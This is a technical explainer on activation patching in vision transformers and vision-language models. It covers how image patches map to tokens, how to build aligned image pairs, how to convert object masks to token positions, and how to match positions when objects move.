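# Matching Positions and Choosing How Many Patches to Replace in Vision Transformer Interventions

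## What it means to replace activations at an image position

Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a neural network's computation affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and records its activations, the vectors it computes between input and output, then runs it on another input and overwrites some of the activations with the recorded ones. If the output moves toward the first input's output, the overwritten activations carried something that the output depends on. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers developed the technique for text-only models, where an activation usually belongs to a word or a piece of a word. In a model that processes images, an activation belongs to a position in a grid, and it is much less obvious which position in one image should supply the activations for a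 given position in another.

### From pixels to patch tokens

A transformer is a network that holds a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates all of them at each layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images with very few changes. Its vision transformer cuts the image into equal squares, called patches. An image of H by W pixels has HW/P² patches if each patch is P pixels wide. For example, a model that accepts 224 by 224 pixel images and uses 16-pixel patches has a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches.

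Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix turns these into one vector, the patch token, and the model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each slot in the sequence. The sequence lists the patches row by row. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the embeddings carry no two-dimensional information when training begins, so the model has to learn which slots are neighbours. Some newer designs, such as the one in *ViT-5* (2026), use rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on the slot. With an added embedding, a copied vector keeps some information about its original slot, whereas rotary encoding rotates the vector according to its new slot.

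The model also puts a class token in front of the patch tokens, which brings the total to 197. This token starts from a learned vector and belongs to no region of the image. Its final state is the summary the model uses to classify the image. Many recent models also have register tokens, which *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) introduced. These are extra learned tokens that start with the same values for every image and that the model discards at the output. The model can use them to store global information that large models otherwise store in a few high-norm patch tokens, meaning ones with unusually long vectors. Darcet and colleagues settled on four registers, and *ViT-5* also uses four. Adding four to the example would bring it to 201 tokens.

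In each layer, an attention step then gives each token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, before and after it in the sequence. A small network (the MLP) then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the vector already in the slot, so the vector is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Replacing activations at a position usually means overwriting the residual stream in one slot at one layer, though a researcher can also overwrite only what the attention step or the MLP adds.

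After a few layers, "the token for this patch" describes only where the vector started, because the vector now also contains information from other patches. *Learning to Look* (2026) demonstrates this by cropping a window out of an image along the token grid, without resizing, so that each patch in the crop has exactly the same pixels as its counterpart in the full image. The features still differ because the patches outside the window no longer take part in attention. By the middle of the network, other tokens have also picked up information from any given patch, and overwriting that patch's own token does not remove the information from them.

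### From the vision encoder into a language model

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and produces text. Most consist of a vision encoder (usually a vision transformer), a projector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model accepts, and the language model itself. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, whose projector was a single learned matrix. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the later LLaVA-1.5 processes an image. The encoder works on 576 patches, and the projector turns their tokens into 576 image tokens, which enter the language model before the question. In the language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an image token from the top row can no longer receive information from the bottom row.

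In the simple case, each patch has its own image token. Qwen3-VL's projector instead merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder outputs into one image token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This would shrink the 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7, or 49 image tokens. Suppose a mug covers exactly four patches, in rows 5 and 6 and columns 3 and 4, counting from zero. Its top-left patch has slot 74 in the encoder (slot 0 holds the class token) and feeds image token 15. After merging, the mug is spread across four image tokens, each made from one mug patch and three background patches.

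Current models differ a good deal here. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, give these counts for the seven models they tested, with one view or tile per image:

| Model | Route into the language model | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | encoder, one token per patch | 576 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | encoder, 1,024 patches merged | 256 |
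| Idefics3-8B | encoder, one view | 169 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | encoder, 2 × 2 merger | 132 (median) |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | encoder and merger | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | encoder, 2 × 2 merger | 70 (median) |
| Gemma 4 12B | no encoder, linear projection only | 280 |

The numbers are medians because the Qwen models adapt the grid to the size of each image. Two photographs of different shapes can therefore produce different numbers of tokens. A replacement requires the source and destination activations to have the same shape, so Bhutani and colleagues gave both images in each pair the same pixel budget.

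"Position" can mean a slot in the vision encoder or a slot in the language model, and the two need not correspond one to one. The language-model sense is harder to apply to Llama-3.2-Vision, because image information reaches its language model through dedicated cross-attention layers. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* needed a separate interface for replacing activations in each model family it studied.

Some models feed in image features at more than one point, so replacing the image tokens at the language model's input leaves the later additions unchanged. Qwen3-VL, for example, adds features from intermediate encoder layers to the image tokens at the first three language-model layers, a design known as DeepStack. How much the later additions matter depends on the model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph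 and supplied the edited version through only some of the entry points. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when the later entry points carried the new colour, and 5% changed when the first one did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the first entry point changed 65–74% of answers and the later ones changed none. Replacing only the input tokens would therefore capture the decisive colour information in Qwen3-VL but miss nearly all of it in the original DeepStack model.

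### Clean and corrupted runs, restoring and disrupting

Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure for text, which has three runs. The clean run uses an input that the model answers correctly, and the researcher stores the activations from this run. The corrupted run uses an altered input that changes the answer. The last run uses the corrupted input again, with some activations overwritten by their clean values. To patch a set S of positions at one layer, the researcher gives every position in S its clean vector and leaves the corrupted vectors at all other positions. The later layers then run as usual.

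The intervention copies activations from a source run into a recipient run. Copying from a clean run into a corrupted one is called restoring (many papers say denoising), and the reverse is called disrupting, or noising.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, copied tokens in both directions between clean and corrupted runs of a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. The clean image has two objects, A and B, and the model answers 2. The corrupted image lacks B, and the model answers 1. Copying B's patch tokens from the clean run into the corresponding empty positions of the corrupted run raised the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty tokens into the clean run lowered it from 2 to 1. Both effects occurred only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the clean run into the corrupted run raised the answer to 2,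 and the reverse copy lowered it to 1, even though A is the same in both images. By then, A's token contained some information about the count of the whole image. The general pattern held over 20 image pairs, though with three or four objects the replacements often failed to restore the full count.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that restoring activations tests whether they are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while disrupting them tests whether they are necessary to keep it. If an output needs information from two tokens, restoring only one has no effect, but disrupting either one breaks the answer. If either token is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting only one has no effect. Image patches are often redundant in this way.

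Bhutani and colleagues observe that overwriting the image tokens of a clean run with corrupted ones is equivalent to restoring the text tokens of a corrupted run, because both leave corrupted image tokens next to clean text tokens. More generally, disrupting any set of positions at a layer of the clean run is identical to restoring all the other positions in the corrupted run, as long as no further image information enters later. Restoring only the mug is therefore equivalent to disrupting everything except the mug, which is a far larger intervention than disrupting the mug.

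### The recovery score

To compare replacements, researchers need a scale. The usual one starts from some measure of the output, most often the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. The recovery score is then

recovery score = (value with replacement − corrupted value) / (clean value − corrupted value)

Suppose the question is whether the mug is to the left or the right of a plate. The clean image, with the mug on the left, gives "left" a lead of 4.0 over "right". The corrupted image, with the mug on the right, gives −2.0. Restoring some tokens brings the lead to 1.0. The score is (1.0 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.5, which means the replacement closed half the gap. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) replaced the output of a whole encoder block, for all tokens, and recovered the clean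 value exactly in every run. If that replacement does not score 1, the code has a bug.

Scores usually lie between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range. A restored activation can push the output even further from the clean answer, which gives a negative score. In the example, a lead of −3.5 would score −0.25. Scores above 1 arise partly because networks contain components that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that restoring many helpful components and none of the opposing ones can look like more than full recovery. A small denominator also inflates scores, so if the clean and corrupted values differ by only 0.1, a shift of 0.3 scores 3. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) leaves its scores unclipped and checks that no pair has a difference between clean and corrupted values near zero. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) scores single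 tokens of vision encoders and reports −0.49 for SmolVLM under blur in a column meant for the strongest token, though that figure comes from a single run.

Scores inside the range can also mislead. A replacement that merely disrupts the computation, leaving "left" and "right" equally likely, moves the lead from −2.0 to 0 and scores 0.33 without restoring any information about the mug. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda, who otherwise favour the logit difference, recommend looking at the score of each answer separately.

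### A changed word and a moved object

Zhang and Nanda's text example replaces "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", and they require the substitute to have the same number of tokens. Similarly, "The mug is left of the plate" and "The mug is right of the plate" differ by one word, and every other word has the same position in both sentences. The researcher knows which position was changed and can treat the altered and unaltered positions as separate groups, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does. Through the layers, the difference also affects the activations of later tokens, but each position still corresponds to the same position in the other sentence.

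In the first image, the mug occupies rows 5 and 6 of columns 3 and 4. In the second, it is 104 pixels, or six and a half patches, further to the right, so in those rows it covers column 10 completely and half of columns 9 and 11. Its footprint has grown from four patches to six, or shrunk to two if only fully covered patches count. Copying the mug's activations from the first image to the same positions in the second puts mug tokens on bare table and leaves the second image's own mug in place. The recipient run then has mug tokens at both locations, so an intermediate recovery score would be hard to interpret.

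A researcher therefore has to decide whether to match positions by their place in the grid or by what they contain, and these are different experiments. The same choice arises in a simple form with video. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) compares videos with their frames in order and shuffled, and copies activations so that each position in the shuffled run receives the vector that the same position had in the unshuffled run.

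How many positions to replace is a separate decision, which the mug's half-covered patches already complicate. For questions about relative position, *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) used very different sets, such as all image tokens, the tokens inside the two objects' bounding boxes, and the whole rows or columns running through the objects. A result from Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) helps explain why replacing whole rows or columns is reasonable. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, they trained simple classifiers to read an object's place in the left-to-right order from its own tokens, and found that the classifiers also worked on background tokens in strips lined up with the object.

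The class token and register tokens have no position in the image, so a bounding box or grid coordinate never selects them. A rule that selects tokens only by image position therefore leaves them at the recipient run's values by default. In the final layers of the counting model, restoring the class token changed the answer, while restoring the objects' own tokens no longer did.

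## Building image pairs whose positions line up

The easiest way to avoid the problem of a moved mug is to keep the mug in the same place in both images. If two images differ only in what one region contains, the patch at row 5, column 3 shows the same part of the scene in both, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which positions correspond. Methods for making such pairs differ in how much of the image they actually keep fixed.

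### What each kind of pair keeps in place

Adding random noise to an image, or to its embeddings, leaves every object where it was, so each position has an obvious counterpart. But noise can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) compared noise with pairs of meaningful images in BLIP, an early vision-language model. With noise, replacing MLP outputs mattered only in the last layers, whereas the meaningful pairs showed effects in the middle layers. They trust the second result more, partly because it agrees with earlier work on language models. That preference is reasonable, but the agreement is not independent evidence that noise gave the wrong answer.

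Their alternative, semantic image pairs, changes one element of the content. For example, one image shows a puppy lying on grass and the other shows a goat lying on grass. The two photographs are unrelated and come from SVO-Probes, a dataset for testing whether models understand verbs. To build it, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, retrieved five images from Google for each combination of subject, verb and object. They kept an image if at least two of three annotators agreed that it showed all three elements. They did not check where the animal was or how much of the frame it filled, so the puppy and the goat share a footprint (the set of grid positions an object covers) only by chance.

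This does not undermine the NOTICE experiments, because Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced activations at text tokens, such as "puppy" in the question, and the question is the same in both runs. Anyone who reused the pairs to copy activations between image positions would have the mug problem again, and the backgrounds would differ too.

Editing a single photograph gets closer to a true swap. Golovanevsky and colleagues also tried this, using the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw a masked part of the image. Some results strayed from the original, and the researchers warn of artefacts such as extra fingers. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs in which an edit changes whether it is safe to do what the question proposes, such as crossing at a traffic light. Both images in a pair have the same dimensions, and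 a mask marks the intended edit. Only 14 pairs are identical outside the mask, because the generative editor also altered other pixels in the remaining 46. Their token grids still line up, but the model's answer could depend partly on an unintended change. A researcher can find such changes by subtracting one image from the other outside the mask.

An edit that changes only an object's colour is safer because the outline stays the same. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pairs like this, but it replaced activations across the full token sequence, so its result does not depend on identifying which patches the object covers.

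Another option is to remove the object and fill the hole with plausible background. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, did this to photographs from COCO, a public dataset with outlined objects. The surroundings stay in place, and the footprint comes from a single mask because no other object replaces the one removed. However, models can infer the missing object from its surroundings. When asked whether the removed object was in the image, the models wrongly answered yes in 56–70% of cases. Asking them to list all objects lowered this to 27–45%. Since the two images have to produce different answers, Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model found the object before removal and not after. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 passed for all three models they studied.

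Synthetic scenes give the most control. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, two objects in a drawn scene swap places and any third object stays where it is. If the two objects have the same outline and sit the same way within their patches, they occupy the same positions in both images, with the objects swapped. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes left-right pairs by flipping natural images horizontally. In a grid with G columns, column c of the original corresponds to column G − 1 − c of the flipped image if preprocessing treats the left and right sides alike. Copying to the same column would therefore misalign the patches, except in the middle column of an odd-width grid.

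### Offsets smaller than a patch

A solid square 32 pixels wide covers exactly four 16-pixel patches if its edges fall on patch borders. If it then moves 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down, it touches nine patches, covering all of one, half of each of four others and a quarter of each of the remaining four. The total area is still four patches' worth (1 + 4 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 4), but more than twice as many tokens now contain part of the square.

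The square touches nine patches at 225 of the 16 × 16 = 256 possible whole-pixel offsets, six patches at 30 of them, and four patches at one.

The offset also changes what each patch contains. If the square moves by 16 pixels, the same pixel blocks reappear one patch over, and the vectors that enter the first layer differ only in their position information. If it moves by 8 pixels, the patch boundaries cut the object in different places. For a textured object, no patch in the second image then has the same pixels as any of the original four, so there is no exact counterpart to copy from.

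Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, avoided the problem by aligning the objects in their images with the patches. They fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. Each object lay inside one patch in models with 32-pixel patches, and inside exactly four in models with 14- or 16-pixel patches. With 16-pixel patches, the objects were about 28 pixels wide and sat in a 32-pixel block, so the researchers could shift each one slightly at random without it entering a fifth patch. A solid 28-pixel square would cover at least 56% of each of its four patches wherever it sat in the block, though thin shapes cover less.

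Each object then has a known, fixed set of tokens, much like a word in a sentence. This let Lepori and colleagues measure how much attention flowed within and between objects, and transfer colour or shape information between whole objects without having to decide whether border patches belonged to an object.

The drawback is that the training images are less realistic, since they show simple shapes on a white background. Lepori and colleagues also tested the models on 1,024 rendered images of 3D objects on a table, where objects could be rotated or partly hidden and did not follow the grid. They used models that started from two common image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. Both had scored above 99% on the drawn shapes, but on the rendered images the CLIP model scored 93.9% and the DINOv2 model scored 48.0%, which is chance level. In the CLIP model, attention within objects and between objects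 peaked in the same layers as it had for the drawn shapes. This is decent evidence that the attention pattern carries over to more realistic images. But Lepori and colleagues did not repeat the interventions on the rendered images, so it is unknown whether those results carry over too.

Alignment might also make the task easier, because the grid already separates the objects. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, tested this with photographs of objects, each 64 pixels wide. In the aligned condition, each object filled a block of 4 by 4 patches (2 by 2 with 32-pixel patches). This allowed only 36 layouts for images with two identical objects and 72 for images with different ones, compared with around 100 million under free placement.

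Alignment did not help. Both groups of vision transformers scored at least 99.5% on new objects of the same kind. On a different kind of object, the models trained on unaligned images did better:

| Patch size | Trained on aligned images | Trained on unaligned images |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| 32 pixels | 82.4% | 96.9% |

Tartaglini and colleagues think the greater variety of layouts explains the gap. Consistent with this, two convolutional networks, which have no patches, also improved by 2 and 4 points. The experiment, which they describe as exploratory, measured only accuracy, but it suggests that alignment is convenient for the researcher without helping the model, and that a model trained only on aligned images may generalise a little worse.

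### Turning a mask into token positions

Photographs rarely respect the grid, so the researcher needs a rule for which tokens belong to an object. The starting point is a mask that marks each pixel as object or background. The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply to the mask every resize, crop or border that preprocessing applies to the image, and keep its values strictly 0 or 1.
2. Cut the mask into the model's patches and compute each patch's coverage, which is the number of object pixels divided by the number of pixels in the patch.
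3. Select patches by a fixed rule, either any coverage above zero or coverage of at least some threshold.
4. Convert row r and column c into a slot number, r × G + c for a grid with G columns, and add the number of tokens that come before the patch tokens.

If the two images contain objects of different shapes, such as the puppy and the goat, the researcher should run this on both masks and take every position that either object covers. Otherwise the replacement may miss part of the larger animal.

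The rule in step 3 affects how many patches are selected. The table shows the number for each rule as the 32-pixel square moves right and down by the same distance.

| Shift | Any overlapping pixel | At least half covered | More than half covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 pixel | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 pixels | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 pixels | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

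If a patch is selected whenever the object overlaps it by even one pixel, a one-pixel offset raises the count from four patches to nine, so a slightly inaccurate mask can add a whole row and column of tokens. A threshold of one half is steadier, but at an offset of 8 pixels the result depends on whether exactly half counts. Thresholds can also miss small or thin things, such as a mug's handle. A 10-pixel square centred on the corner where four patches meet covers about 10% of each, so a half-coverage rule would select none of them.

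Schaumlöffel and colleagues select every token that shares at least one pixel with the object, and Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues likewise select the tokens whose patches overlap the edited region. This seems the better default for in-place edits. The extra border patches show nearly the same background in both images, so including them adds little unrelated change, whereas omitting part of the object could leave some of the corrupted evidence in place. The argument is weaker when the backgrounds differ, because the border tokens then bring in changes unrelated to the object.

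Border tokens, where the rules disagree, make up more than half of a typical object's footprint. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' photographs, the average object covered 8% of the grid in LLaVA-1.5, or about 46 of 576 tokens. Removing the outermost ring of the object's tokens left 3%. To test how much this changes a model's answers, Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed footprints of different sizes.

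### Resizing, borders, tiles and merged tokens

A mask drawn on the original photograph is usable only after it has gone through the same preprocessing as the image. For example, a photograph might be 640 pixels wide and 480 high, with a mug between x = 200 and 300 and y = 150 and 260, counting y from the top.

LLaVA-1.5 pads the image to a square and then resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, which gives 24 by 24 patches of 14 pixels. If the padding is split evenly, the photograph gets blank strips of 80 pixels above and below. The scale is 336/640 = 0.525, so a point (x, y) moves to (0.525x, 0.525(y + 80)). Dividing each new coordinate by 14 and rounding down gives the column and row. The mug covers columns 7 to 11 and rows 8 to 12, which is 25 tokens under the any-overlap rule. Leaving out the strips would give rows 5 to 9, which is three rows too high. The strips take up six rows, or 144 of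 the 576 tokens.

Other models crop the image instead. If preprocessing scales the shorter side to 336 pixels and keeps the central square, the scale is 0.7 and the crop removes 56 pixels from each side, or 80 pixels of the original image. The same mug now covers columns 6 to 10 and rows 7 to 12, or 30 tokens.

Both images in a pair should have the same dimensions. Preprocessing crops or pads a 640 by 480 photograph differently from a square one and may also scale it differently, so the same row of the patch grid can show different heights in the two scenes even if the camera never moved.

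InternVL-3.5 adds two complications. It resizes the photograph and splits it into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. The number of tiles depends on the image's size and shape. The model also makes a 448 by 448 thumbnail of the whole image. The encoder processes each tile separately. Each 2 by 2 group of patches is then merged into one image token, so a tile's 32 by 32 patches become 16 by 16 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

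Suppose the model splits the example photograph into three tiles across and two down, which makes it 1,344 by 896 pixels. The mug now stretches from x = 420 to 630 and from y = 280 to about 485. There are tile borders at x = 448 and y = 448, so the mug lies across four tiles, and it appears again in the thumbnail:

| Part of the input | Rows | Columns | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left tile | 10–15 | 15 | 6 |
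| Top-middle tile | 10–15 | 0–6 | 42 |
| Bottom-left tile | 0–1 | 15 | 2 |
| Bottom-middle tile | 0–1 | 0–6 | 14 |
| Thumbnail | 5–8 | 5–7 | 12 |

That makes 76 image tokens out of 1,792, in five separate groups. Tokens that are neighbours in the photograph can be far apart in the sequence. If the model lists the tiles row by row, the token at row 10, column 15 of the first tile is number 175, counting from zero, and the token just to its right in the photograph is number 416. The encoder also processed these tiles separately, so no information passed there between the parts of the mug on either side of the border.

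Replacing only the 64 tile tokens leaves a complete mug in the thumbnail, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues projected their object masks onto both views.

Merging also makes alignment stricter. Moving an object by one 14-pixel patch within a tile keeps its patches intact but changes which patches the model merges. To preserve the merged tokens' contents, the object has to move by a multiple of 28 pixels after resizing. For the tiles in this example, that is about 13 pixels across or 15 down in the original photograph. The thumbnail is coarser, so the object must move 40 pixels across or 30 down to meet the same condition there. Those larger steps work for both the tiles and the thumbnail, although the tile borders may then cut the mug in a different place.

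## Matching positions when the object has moved

Some experiments need the object to move, for example when a researcher wants to know how a model represents a mug's location.

Suppose that in the source image the mug covers columns 3 and 4 and a plate covers columns 6 and 7, both in rows 5 and 6. The recipient image is identical except that the mug is 96 pixels further to the right, in columns 9 and 10. This is a move of exactly six patches, so the grid cuts the mug in the same way in both images. The model has to say whether the mug is to the left or the right of the plate. There are at least six ways to copy the mug's activations:

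| Rule | Columns copied | Mugs in the recipient run afterwards | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index matching, source footprint | 3–4 to 3–4 | two | whether an extra mug on the left changes the answer |
| Index matching, both footprints | 3–4 to 3–4, 9–10 to 9–10 | one, on the left | whether the two regions together determine the answer |
| Object matching | 3–4 to 9–10 | one, on the right | whether the mug's vectors carry its old location |
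| Whole-patch shift, then index matching | 9–10 to 9–10 | one, on the right | whether the vectors carry the mug's relation to the plate |
| Feature matching | each token to its most similar counterpart | depends on the matches | whether similar parts are interchangeable |
| Subspace replacement | part of each vector, 3–4 to 9–10 | one, on the right, with one property changed | whether the mug's tokens share a code for that property |

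Index matching copies each token to the same row and column in the other image. Object matching copies tokens from where the object lies in one image to where it lies in the other.

### Copying to the same row and column

Copying only the source footprint leaves two mugs in the recipient. If the answer changes to "left", the inserted tokens had more influence than the original mug. If it stays at "right", the original mug may have had more influence, or the inserted tokens may contain no information about location. Copying only columns 9 and 10 covers the recipient's mug with bare table and leaves no mug, which may lower the model's confidence in "right" without adding any evidence for "left".

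Index matching on both footprints avoids this by erasing the old mug and inserting the new one in a single step. The two footprints together contain eight tokens. If the mug had moved by only one patch, they would overlap in column 4 and contain six. Index matching also keeps every vector at the position where the model computed it, so no token carries information about the wrong position.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) used this rule for points in scatter plots in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. They noted that applying it before the first attention block amounts to swapping the images, so a recovery score of 1 at the input only confirms that the masks cover everything that differs between the images. Scores at later layers are more informative.

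This replacement is limited because it changes the mug's content and location together. If it still restores the answer "left" at layer 6, the model might be getting the location from the contents of the mug's vectors, from the presence of mug-like vectors in columns 3 and 4, or even from the empty table in columns 9 and 10. To tell these apart, the researcher has to put the mug's tokens in positions they did not come from.

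### Copying to where the object is now

With object matching, the recipient run still has one mug, in its usual slots, but the mug's vectors come from a run where the mug was on the left. If the answer changes to "left", the vectors carried the mug's location. If it doesn't, the model may rely on which slots contain the mug, or other tokens, such as the plate's, may still encode the original location.

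For other questions, location is a nuisance variable. Suppose the source mug is red, the recipient mug is blue, and the researcher only wants to know whether the intervention transfers "red". If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the wrong location may have interfered with the colour.

Object matching also mixes two kinds of location, because the source mug was both further left in the image and to the left of the plate. Shifting the source image before running the model separates the two. If the whole scene moves six patches to the right, with more table filling the gap, the mug lands in columns 9 and 10 and the plate in columns 12 and 13. The mug is now in the same grid position as the recipient's mug but still to the left of its own plate. If copying columns 9 and 10 changes the answer to "left", the mug's tokens must contain something about its relation to the plate.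 The shift is only possible if the image has enough room. If the plate had been one column further right, the shift would have pushed part of it off the 14-column grid.

Cui and colleagues used the same contrast to study what the tokens contain, which is evidently both a square's absolute position in the image and its rank in a row. They drew three coloured squares in a row, in two layouts, so that the rightmost square of one layout occupied the same place as the leftmost square of the other. A classifier trained on tokens from both layouts learned to identify each square's rank. By layer 10 of the vision encoder it was over 99% accurate for both Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL, which would be impossible if the tokens recorded only absolute position. But a classifier trained on one layout scored at most 10% on the other for Gemma 3 and 17–60% for Qwen2-VL, so it had learned to use absolute position,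 which was enough to determine rank within a single layout.

A shift could also disturb the features in ways unrelated to the experiment. In *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, Wang (2026) moved images by up to twelve patches across a larger blank canvas and tested how well the encoder's features distinguished left parts of an object from right parts, such as a cat's two eyes. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for both DINOv2 and a version of it adapted for matching. This suggests that shifting does little to disturb the features, although individual vectors can change while average accuracy stays the same.

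### What travels with a copied token

How much location a copied vector contains depends on the model's position encoding and on the layer.

In a model with added position embeddings, the mug's top-left token starts as e + p(5,3), where e comes from the pixels and p(5,3) is the embedding for row 5, column 3. After object matching, the slot for row 5, column 9 contains e + p(5,3) when it should contain e + p(5,9). At the input, the researcher can fix this exactly by adding p(5,9) − p(5,3) to the copied vector. The fix becomes less accurate with depth, because the vector still contains p(5,3) but also contains other terms that earlier layers computed from it.

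Rotary encoding depends on the new slot, so the mug's tokens need no correction at the input and behave as though they had always been in columns 9 and 10. This is no longer true in later layers, because what each token receives through attention depends on its distance from the other tokens. Information about the layout therefore gradually becomes part of the token's vector and moves with it to the new slot.

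Cui and colleagues measured how quickly this happens by training a separate classifier on the squares' tokens at each encoder layer. With three possible positions, chance accuracy is 33%.

| Encoder layer | Gemma 3 (added embeddings) | Qwen2-VL (rotary encoding) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 29.4% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

So rotary encoding keeps location information out of a copied token only in the first few layers. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) also found location information in the output features of DINOv3, another encoder that uses rotary encoding.

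In other models, much of this information disappears before the image tokens reach the language model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the exact row and column of each token in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. The classifiers did well in the early layers of the vision encoders and poorly in the last ones, and after the projector the signal was strong only at the four corners of the image. Accuracy rose again inside the language model, peaking around layers 12 and 13 in the two LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL. These results are compatible with those for Gemma and Qwen, because the encoders are different and picking one of three positions is far easier than picking one of 24 rows. For LLaVA, they suggest that copying a mug's tokens at the language model's input carries over little information about their exact position, while copying them at layer 12 carries over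 a lot.

Given these differences, it's better to measure the effect than to assume it. A direct test is to copy the same object from another location:

1. Make a second image in which the mug is a whole number of patches away and everything else is unchanged.
2. Copy the mug's tokens from this image onto the recipient's mug, one layer at a time.
3. Ask one question about the mug's location and another about its colour or what it is.
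4. As a control, repeat the copy from an image in which the mug has stayed put but the table has a different texture.

If the location answer changes and the other answer doesn't, the copied tokens contained information about the object's old location. If both answers get worse, copying the tokens probably just damaged the computation. The control measures how much of the change comes from using another run's activations at all.

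Cui and colleagues did something similar with the image tokens in the language model. They replaced the tokens of each of the three objects with tokens of the same object from an image where it was alone in the centre, and replaced the background tokens with those from a blank image. The model then had to name an object or its colour from its position relative to the middle one. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on coloured squares and to 43% on pictures of real objects. Gemma 3's fell from 98–99% to 57% and 54%. Pixtral-12B was an exception on coloured shapes, where its accuracy rose from 55% to 78%.

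The drops confirm that the original tokens contained location information that the models used. They don't show that the information was in the objects' own tokens, because the background changed at the same time. When Cui and colleagues exchanged the left and right squares, the answer changed reliably only if they also exchanged the surrounding strips. Replacing the objects alone, the background alone and then both would show how much each contributes.

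### Matching by feature similarity

All these rules assume the researcher can tell which parts of the two objects correspond. This is easy if the mug has only slid along the table. If it has turned or moved closer to the camera, or if the second image shows a different mug, the researcher could use a similarity measure to pair the parts.

Computer vision has a well-studied version of this problem called semantic correspondence, the task of finding the same part in two images of different objects, such as the left ear of two cats. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) showed that a vision transformer could do this without further training. It used DINO, an encoder trained on images without labels, and took one vector per patch from inside the attention steps. These vectors grouped by body part even across species, while those from a vision transformer trained to classify images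 grouped mostly by species.

To use such features for an intervention, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Compute a feature vector for every patch in both images.
2. For source patch i and recipient patch j, compute the cosine similarity s(i,j), which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.
3. Find the most similar recipient patch for each source patch, and the most similar source patch for each recipient patch.
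4. Keep only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs that choose each other.
5. Copy the activations of the model under study between the paired positions.

Step 4 removes many bad matches. For example, the source mug's handle might be most similar to the rim of the recipient's plate, at 0.71. If that rim is more similar to the rim of the source plate, at 0.90, the method drops the pair. But this may leave some of the mug's tokens unmatched.

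Optimal transport matches every token even when the objects differ in size. Each of the m source tokens has weight 1/m, and each of the n recipient tokens has weight 1/n. The method finds non-negative amounts T(i,j) that minimise the sum of T(i,j) × (1 − s(i,j)), such that the amounts leaving each source token add up to 1/m and the amounts reaching each recipient token add up to 1/n.

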